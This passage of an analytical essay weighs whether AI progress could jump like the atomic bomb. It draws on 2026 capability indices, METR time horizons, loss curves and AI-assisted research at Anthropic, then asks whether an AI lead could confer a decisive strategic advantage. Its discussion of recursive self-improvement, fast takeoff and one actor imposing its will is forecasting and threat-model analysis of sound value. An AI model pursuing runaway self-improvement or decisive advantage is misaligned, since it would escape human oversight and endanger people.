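Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research helps, and β measures how much harder each further gain becomes. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, I rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress therefore speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. If β is 1, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and about 13% more when r is 0.83.

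The best data come from computer chess, where one group of economists estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for other kinds of software were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. AI research could therefore be on either side of the threshold. The model overestimates growth by leaving out the computing power that experiments need, and underestimates it by assuming that nobody adds computers.

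In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) objects that comparing AI to an explosion makes people imagine sudden destruction. A fast takeoff is a rapid rise in the AI's intelligence, which need not change the world violently. He argues that a fast takeoff would be less disruptive than a slow one, because a more intelligent system would act with more care and insight. But he assumes that the system already has the right goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone knows how to ensure this.

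### The energy-gap argument

The historical argument does not depend on a runaway process. Fat Man was 2,500 times as powerful per kilogram as the best chemical explosive, and AI researchers might similarly find a new principle that makes the earlier trend in AI progress irrelevant.

This argument is strongest as a warning about trends. A trend shows how quickly people have been improving the methods they know, but physical limits determine what another method could do. A critic on the forum LessWrong points out that a physicist of the early twentieth century could have estimated the potential power of nuclear weapons from the masses of uranium and lighter atoms, but not from the rate at which conventional explosives were improving. On this view, anyone who wants to predict AI should study the physical limits of computation instead of past inventions.

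Grace thinks the two arguments are almost unrelated. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, in a loose sense, so chain reactions alone cannot explain the leap. The leap came from moving between two natural energy sources on very different scales, with nothing in between. She sees no obvious counterpart to this gap in AI.

She also considers whether the critical mass caused the leap by ruling out small, weak nuclear weapons. She answers that nobody knew fissile material mattered until less than seven years before the first test. Even if nuclear weapons had grown stronger gradually over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The critical mass can therefore explain only a tiny part of the leap.

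Chemical explosives support her point. They also have a threshold, since a detonation dies out in a stick of explosive that is too thin, but this never produced a sudden leap in the power of explosives. A threshold inside a device and a leap between technologies can therefore occur separately.

The two arguments therefore lend each other little support. The factor of 2,500 is not evidence for recursive self-improvement, and doubting recursive self-improvement does not rule out a new kind of AI that is far better than the old.

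### Why the bomb may be an exception

Christiano, who generally expects AI to improve gradually, accepts that nuclear weapons were a real discontinuity. He argues in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that the case for a discontinuity is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, for three reasons. Physics allows only a few ways to store energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear. Success in war depends heavily on energy per kilogram. And it is hard to make a nuclear weapon cheaper by making it worse.

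He adds that nuclear power does not seem to have been a major discontinuity. Power stations use the same fuel and cross the same critical threshold as bombs, but their customers care about the price of electricity, not the weight of the fuel. The energy gap made nuclear technology much more useful only where people needed more energy per kilogram.

AI fails Christiano's third test most clearly, because developers can easily make models cheaper by making them worse. Nobody therefore has to buy AI in Grace's large buckets. On one day in July 2026, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, which scored 161, 159 and 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI. The index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, lists well over a hundred models, with scores from 54 upwards and no large gap near the top.

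This does not rule out a gap higher up. The list covers only the methods people have tried, just as a list of explosives in 1940 would have covered only chemical ones. But a new principle with enormous potential may perform poorly at first. Korzekwa argues that the laser's basic advantage over other lamps was at least as large as the bomb's over TNT, yet the first laser was not very useful. A crude laser, unlike a crude bomb, was cheap to build and improve. AI researchers are in a position more like that of the laser's developers, because they can test most new ideas on small models first.

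One of Christiano's commenters thinks the bomb is a poor analogy for a different reason. The United States invented the bomb in 1945 but could not mass-produce it until after 1950, whereas software is easy to copy. If so, even a small leap in AI could quickly have large effects. However, running many copies takes computer chips, which also have to be manufactured.

### Base rates and thresholds

Shah and colleagues assume that AI will have no large jumps in general ability as long as computing power, data and research effort rise gradually. They cite the AI Impacts investigation as evidence that large jumps are rare when many people are trying to improve something. Research of this kind splits into many smaller problems. If all must be solved, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If solving any one brings progress, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and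 large surprises tend to average out.

The Manhattan Project shows how the first half of this reasoning can fail. The project had to solve many separate problems, and no progress on bomb design could produce a nuclear explosion until the factories had delivered enough fissile material. These bottlenecks kept the yield at zero, and then the project overcame them within a few months. Progress in AI is less likely to stay hidden like this, because a model that is bad at one task can still be useful for others.

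In the DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues treat thresholds as the best argument for a jump. AI might, for instance, gain many new abilities at once when its reasoning becomes coherent enough. A known example of a threshold is that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, helps only models above a certain size. But average performance with this technique rises smoothly as models grow, and the threshold is just the size at which it starts to beat a direct answer. Shah and colleagues expect the effect of thresholds to be small, since other technologies also have them and rarely jump.

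Shah and colleagues' evidence from AI mostly fits this view. Researchers have predicted average scores on broad tests to within about 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computing power. Single tasks are less predictable. Accuracy jumped dramatically with GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and with GPT-4 on a test of hindsight bias. But Shah and colleagues found few such jumps, and both of these involved about ten times as much computing power as before.

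Some apparent leaps come from how a task is scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. Scoring each step separately would show a steady improvement.

Shah and colleagues concede more about time. They think there is a significant chance of a large jump in calendar time if AI takes over AI research. They still count this as continuous, because the amount of research effort, including the AI's own, would rise just as sharply. By the same reasoning, a nuclear explosion is continuous when plotted against the number of neutrons. Their definition is useful only if AI also speeds up safety research, as they hope, so that people still have as much research to rely on between one level of ability and the next.

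### Smooth curves drawn afterwards

Critics on LessWrong object to the practice of looking for smooth trends in the history of technology. They argue that anyone who can choose the measure and the dates can make almost any invention look gradual. The atomic bomb looks unremarkable when measured by energy per dollar, but one critic says nobody would have thought to plot that trend in advance. He expects that if people survived a very fast AI takeoff, an economics blogger would afterward plot every intermediate system and conclude that each was only a modest improvement on the last.

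The choice of measure can also exaggerate a leap. The same critic says that the first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the delay in communication more than ten-million-fold. AI Impacts instead measured the time to send a whole short message and reported a 78-fold improvement from the second cable.

Korzekwa replied that he was describing a common pattern rather than a law, and that the bomb's history makes him more worried about AI. Shah and colleagues partly agree with the critics. They acknowledge that researchers may pick a smooth measure only after the natural one has jumped, and that people often care about the natural one. For example, a customer wants to know whether the AI finished the job, not how many steps it got right.

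These objections are good reasons to distrust a measure chosen after the event. They apply less to AI in late 2026, because the main measures were already in use when the newest models appeared.

### A jump on the capability index

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, beating the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had found in September that the record was rising by 14 points a year, so 5 points equals about four months of progress. The introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was a larger jump:

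| Advance | Gain (points) | Earlier pace (points per year) | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, first reasoning models, September 2024 | 6.6 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 5 | 14 | Less than 0.4 |
| A moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard | 140 | 14 | 10 |

Neither jump comes close to meeting AI Impacts' standard. A gain of 140 points would be larger than the difference between Fable 5.2 and the weakest model on Epoch AI's list, a small model from 2023. But the standard is hard to meet in a field that moves this quickly, so a leap in AI could matter a lot without meeting it.

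Fable 5.2 was also not clearly off the trend. Extending the trend to early November gives a score of about 168, with a 90% chance that the next record would fall between about 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 was at the upper edge of that range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but say it is only one data point. Epoch had also just changed how it calculates the index, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average.

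The record may have started rising faster. It stood at 162.5 in June, up 11.5 points in five months, or about 28 a year. That is twice the earlier pace, but the result depends heavily on the dates chosen, since no model released between June and mid-August beat the record.

### Longer tasks at a steady pace

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months.

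The horizon therefore grows about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier update, already gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, half the 7 months in METR's original estimate. The doubling time has hardly changed since that update, whereas in a runaway process it should keep shrinking.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that in January 2026 she guessed the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March, a new model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours had convinced her that her forecasts were much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had added harder tasks in the meantime.

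These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizable jump. The 95% confidence interval for the March model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a model at the top of that range would be about 13 months ahead of one at the bottom.

Models also remain weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If AI research depends on this kind of judgment, the models' weakness at it could prevent a runaway process, at least until they improve.

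### The break in OpenAI's loss

The sharpest change of 2026 is in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

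Nine months at the new rate equals more than five years at the old one, which puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend, much further than Fable 5.2 was on the capability index. But several models contributed to the gain, so it looks more like a faster rate than a single leap. METR's method also fits two straight lines with different slopes, so it isn't designed to detect a one-time drop.

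The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model from about March 2026 combined two years of research that had not yet produced gains. The company could then quickly use the extra computing power that had become available. AI Impacts would not count such catching up after a standstill as a discontinuity. If gw is right, the loss should soon return to a slower decline, whereas the fast decline should continue or get steeper if AI is now driving the progress.

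A lower loss does not translate directly into ability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki, also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect this stage.

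OpenAI's loss shows a break that does not appear in the Epoch index or METR's own capability index. METR hypothesized on 5 December that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use long answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's note had less review than its usual reports. Until someone explains the mismatch, the loss is weak evidence that AI in general is improving seven times as fast.

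### Signs of a feedback loop

The most direct evidence on self-improvement comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes most of the speedup to AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

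Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), redrew METR's public graph and found that the data also fit a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR rejects a jump alone as the explanation, but a jump combined with a moderate acceleration is harder to rule out.

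The evidence from 2026 therefore shows no jump anywhere near as large as that of 1945. AI progress has sped up on some measures, and there is probably a feedback loop, since AI now does part of the work of improving AI. It is much less clear whether that loop could sustain itself.

Fermi's pile gives a rough idea of the difference. A pile with a multiplication factor of 0.5 doubles the number of fissions from an outside source of neutrons, but the reaction stops without that source. If human researchers are the source, and AI's help explains all of the doubling at Anthropic, the factor is about 0.5. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to factors of about 0.2 to 0.7. On this reading, AI research is well below critical mass, where the factor reaches 1.

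The comparison is reassuring only if the factor stays where it is. It should rise as models get better at research, and an increase from 0.5 to 0.75 would double the pace again. The data don't show how quickly it is rising or whether it will level off before reaching 1. Public tests can also miss a jump in a model that a company has built but not released.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND say the most relevant early sign of a discontinuity is how much AI speeds up AI research, and they want companies to track this in a standard way. They suggest that governments rethink their plans if AI automates more than half of AI research or can complete software projects that take several weeks. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then within about six months public models will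 complete two-week projects (about 80 hours of work) half the time.

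## The Manhattan Project as a model for AI development

People also compare AI with the Manhattan Project because the United States spent heavily on a single secret project, built the bomb first and kept its monopoly for four years. If AI follows this pattern, a few developers will make the largest gains, and a modest lead could give one country great power over the others.

### From a manifesto to federal policy

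Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches people at all mental tasks. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive in a war.

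Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* mostly uses the bomb as a precedent for how governments behave. The US government gave Fermi and Szilard little help until most of the relevant scientists believed in the bomb, and then it moved very fast. Aschenbrenner expects the same with AI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that his premises also fit other technologies that never led to such a project.

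In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The recommendation, the first in its *2024 Report to Congress*, called for long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating that would put their orders ahead of most others. The Manhattan Project had similar priority, but it spent its money on government-owned factories.

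Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. His department posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* In November 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, which the department leads. The mission's goal is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

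Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7% a year. That would be a remarkable achievement for science as a whole, but the plan is for steady improvement rather than a single leap like Fat Man. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in a *Financial Times* column, thinks the White House linked Genesis to the Manhattan Project to convey urgency, tragedy and reassurance at once, none of which implies a sudden jump in what AI can do.

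### Money and who provides it

AI already receives a much larger share of the economy than the bomb did:

| | Manhattan Project | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | US government | Mostly companies and their investors |
| Spending in a year (share of US GDP) | 0.4% at its peak | About 2% |
| Leading developers | 1 | 3 |
| Time for a rival to catch up | 4 years | About a week to several months |
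| Scarce inputs | Uranium-235 and plutonium | Advanced chips and electricity |
| What a spy could steal | Designs | Designs and finished models |

Early in 2025, The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* put 0.4% of GDP at about $100 billion, roughly the yearly investment then committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture. A year later, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were planning about $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, or about 2% of US GDP, mostly on data centers. Some of that money goes abroad or pays for ordinary cloud computing. Even so, the whole Manhattan Project cost about $36 billion in today's money, which the four companies would spend in about three weeks at that rate.

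Heavy spending does not guarantee a jump. Aschenbrenner notes that the B-29 bomber cost more than the Manhattan Project. It flew faster and farther and carried more than earlier bombers, but it was nowhere near thousands of times better. The two projects had similar budgets and the same wartime urgency, so the difference in results came from the physics.

The source of the money may matter more than the amount. Tooze regards the Manhattan Project as the model of state-run industrial policy, while AI grew out of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for AI development with their own cash and have since raised money on Wall Street. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

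AI companies that depend on customers and lenders have to show results, so they release a model every few months, and rivals and the public see most of the progress in stages. The Manhattan Project had no customers, and even the vice president did not know about it, so outsiders saw nothing until the bomb was finished.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Aschenbrenner expected two or three leading developers, and this forecast has held up well. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. The field behind them is much larger. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Companies therefore do most of the work, but fewer developers could take the lead than the number of models suggests.

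Rival AI developers catch up quickly. Eight days after Claude Fable 5.2 set its record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind the leading models.

Release dates are an imperfect measure of a company's lead, because companies keep stronger models to themselves and can time a release to respond to a competitor. A company could privately be several months ahead, but no public evidence suggests that any company is years ahead.

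It is also harder to tell when a rival has caught up in AI than it was with nuclear weapons. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still doubted the result. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that no similar evidence would reveal a rival's first superintelligent AI. A country might therefore fall far behind without responding, and the leader might not know how much time it had.

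### Fissile material, chips and power

Klyman and Piliero accept one similarity between the bomb and AI: both need physical inputs that few countries can make. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that chips are much harder to control than fissile material. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may eventually make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Export controls delay a technology's spread to other countries but don't prevent it permanently.

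A shortage also has different effects. A country with slightly less than a critical mass of uranium cannot build a bomb, but a developer with too few chips can still train a smaller model, or train the same one more slowly. Chip controls therefore tend to keep a rival somewhat behind, while a lack of fissile material can prevent it from building a weapon at all.

Electricity limits how fast developers can expand. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach cites an estimate that data centers drew 22% more grid power in 2025, and reports that Meta ordered ten gas plants for a single planned site in Louisiana. Aschenbrenner had asked, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" He meant the answer to be no, but a Stargate site with an eventual capacity of 5 gigawatts is now under construction there.

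Power plants take years to build and are easy to see from space, so rivals would have plenty of warning of a leap in AI that depended on new ones. They could have almost no warning if the leap came from a better algorithm that ran on existing data centers.

### Was a four-year lead decisive?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano suggests that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons gave such an advantage, and that this is a much shorter lead than would be needed with any other technology. His best guess is that two years would not have been enough. He offers both figures tentatively and asks readers who know the history better to correct him.

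Several did. One objected that the United States had too few bombs, and the stockpile figures support this. At the Strategic Bombing Survey's rate of 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs for each atomic bomb, the whole American stockpile at the end of each year compares as follows with the 1.3 million tons that the Allies dropped on Germany:

| End of year | Atomic bombs | Equivalent in ordinary bombs (tons) | Share of tonnage dropped on Germany |
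|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 19,000 | 1% |
| 1948 | 50 | 105,000 | 8% |
| 1949 | 170 | 357,000 | 27% |
| 1950 | 299 | 628,000 | 48% |

The monopoly ended in August 1949, just as the stockpile was becoming large. The table also assumes that every bomb reached its target. Critics of Christiano's claim doubted that B-29s could have got past the new jet fighters, and one, citing a history, said that most of the bombs of 1948 were unusable for lack of maintenance. Another noted that the Soviet nuclear programme was scattered across secret sites, that the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in response, and that using every bomb in a first strike would have left the United States with none.

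A defender of the claim replied that the arsenal was small because the United States had chosen not to exploit its lead. If wartime production had continued, there would have been more bombs, in better condition. The defender also argued that the goal would have been surrender, not total destruction, and that a few successful attacks on capitals and centers of war production might have achieved it.

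This is possible, but the advantage would then come from much more than a lead in one technology, because the country would also have kept its economy and air force on a war footing for years. One commenter similarly argued that a four-year lead in fighter aircraft, tanks or code-breaking would also have decided the Second World War. If so, nuclear weapons are not unusual in that a four-year lead in them would be decisive.

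American leaders also held back for political reasons. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design Fat Man, favored a preventive attack, but few officials wanted to start another war and kill millions of people. Some planners thought the Soviet Union would need 10 or 20 years to build a bomb, which made an attack seem less urgent. Without a war, the monopoly achieved little. It did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948 or building its own bomb.

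Keeping the monopoly would also have required good intelligence. One participant in the discussion doubted that the United States could have found every later nuclear programme, and gave Israel as an example. In 1968 the CIA thought Israel might begin a weapons programme within several years, but by the participant's account Israel had built a bomb in 1966.

The history therefore supports a weaker claim than Christiano's. By 1949 or 1950, the United States probably could have done enormous damage to the Soviet Union without suffering a nuclear attack in return. It is much more doubtful that it could have imposed its will on the whole world.

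### What changes when the weapon is software

The objection that bombs were scarce is the weakest one when applied to AI, because a developer that trains a much better model can copy it immediately and run it on all the chips it already has.

An AI model is easier to steal than an atomic bomb was because it can be copied. Soviet spies could steal the design of Fat Man but not the factories needed to make it. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, has the finished product, although running it widely takes many chips. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) considers it almost certain that Chinese agents have penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If that is right, a large lead could disappear overnight. Aschenbrenner thinks this danger alone is almost enough to justify a government project.

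Faster progress would also make a short lead more valuable. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems that automate research to make a decade's advances in a year. If military technology advanced ten times as fast as it did in the 1940s, Christiano's four years would shrink to about five months, which is consistent with Aschenbrenner's claim that months could matter.

Governments might not speed up as much. They would still have to test new weapons, train people to use them and decide whether to risk a war. A five-month lead could end before a cautious president agreed to use it.

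### Whether an AI lead would cancel deterrence

When the United States built the atomic bomb in 1945, no other country had nuclear weapons. A country that takes the lead in AI now will face nuclear-armed rivals, and even an overwhelming lead may not let it dictate to a government that can destroy its cities.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made this argument in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's submarines, mobile launchers and missile silos at once, without having tested the plan. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. AI could help find these weapons, but the defender has cheap countermeasures such as decoys, netting over roads and faster trucks.

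They also doubt that great superiority lets a country make others obey. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they have had little success coercing North Korea on matters it cares about.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues instead that the obstacles to a disarming strike are mainly costs, and that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop any surviving missiles.

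By Pimpale's figures, research and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending at two American rocket companies, and making and launching the rockets accounts for the rest. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold reduction, making and launching the rockets would also have to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale thinks this is plausible because production includes a lot of engineering work, and because some expensive components contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

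His missile defense example requires an even larger change. In it, a missile costs $1 million and the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold drop would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the other side could still add cheap decoys.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion, because AI might improve faster than the threatened countries can adapt. Rivals would notice a country filling the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in its software for analyzing satellite images it already collects. Such an improvement could briefly make a first strike look possible.

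However, AI may help the defender just as suddenly. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the fear of disarming strikes with RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI will make deception more effective. An attacker who suspects that some targets are fakes has good reason not to attack.

Deterrence would probably survive a lead of the size seen in 2026. A much larger lead could weaken it, but the leader would still need time to build hardware and would have to be nearly certain of success. Even the belief that a rival might soon be able to strike could be dangerous. Pimpale expects threatened countries to enlarge their arsenals and prepare to launch more quickly.

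### Other models for AI

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel prefers to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. On that model, the gains come as many businesses gradually learn to use a general technology, and the country that invents it may not benefit most. The Modern War Institute article cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding to support a similar view. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and a country's ability to adopt such technologies often mattered more than its ability to invent them. Lilian Coral's *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* proposes the Human Genome Project as a model and calls the nuclear analogy counterproductive.

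In its case against non-proliferation as a template for AI, AI Frontiers argues that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI depends on how well it performs. The second country to build the bomb therefore soon gains much of what the first has, whereas the second in AI has a useful but weaker product and may stay behind as long as the technology keeps improving. An AI lead could thus matter less at first than a lead in nuclear weapons but last longer. AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence might be an exception and give its inventor a lasting advantage.

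Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but she finds one useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision that harms millions of people. The harm from AI comes later, though, through the people who use a released model. She wants the government to have more time to deal with these dangers.

Aschenbrenner has the same worry about company heads and concludes that the government should take charge. He acknowledges that AI has civilian uses, but points out that nuclear technology does too. He compares AGI to nuclear weapons rather than the internet because he expects it to decide military power, and he thinks no private company should control something that important. Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, also prefers the nuclear comparison to one with the Industrial Revolution. He cites systemic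 risk, the need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship, speculation and inadequate institutions.

These defenses do not depend on AI having a critical mass or a gap like the one between chemical and nuclear energy, since AI can be dangerous and concentrated in a few companies without either. But concentration and high stakes are not evidence that AI will improve suddenly. Three companies that keep overtaking one another can produce very powerful systems through a long series of small steps.

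A government project could make gains in AI more sudden, at least for outsiders. If the three leading developers merged and stopped releasing their best models, competitors would no longer be close behind, and customers wouldn't see each improvement. The public might then learn about several years of progress all at once, as it did with the atomic bomb in August 1945.
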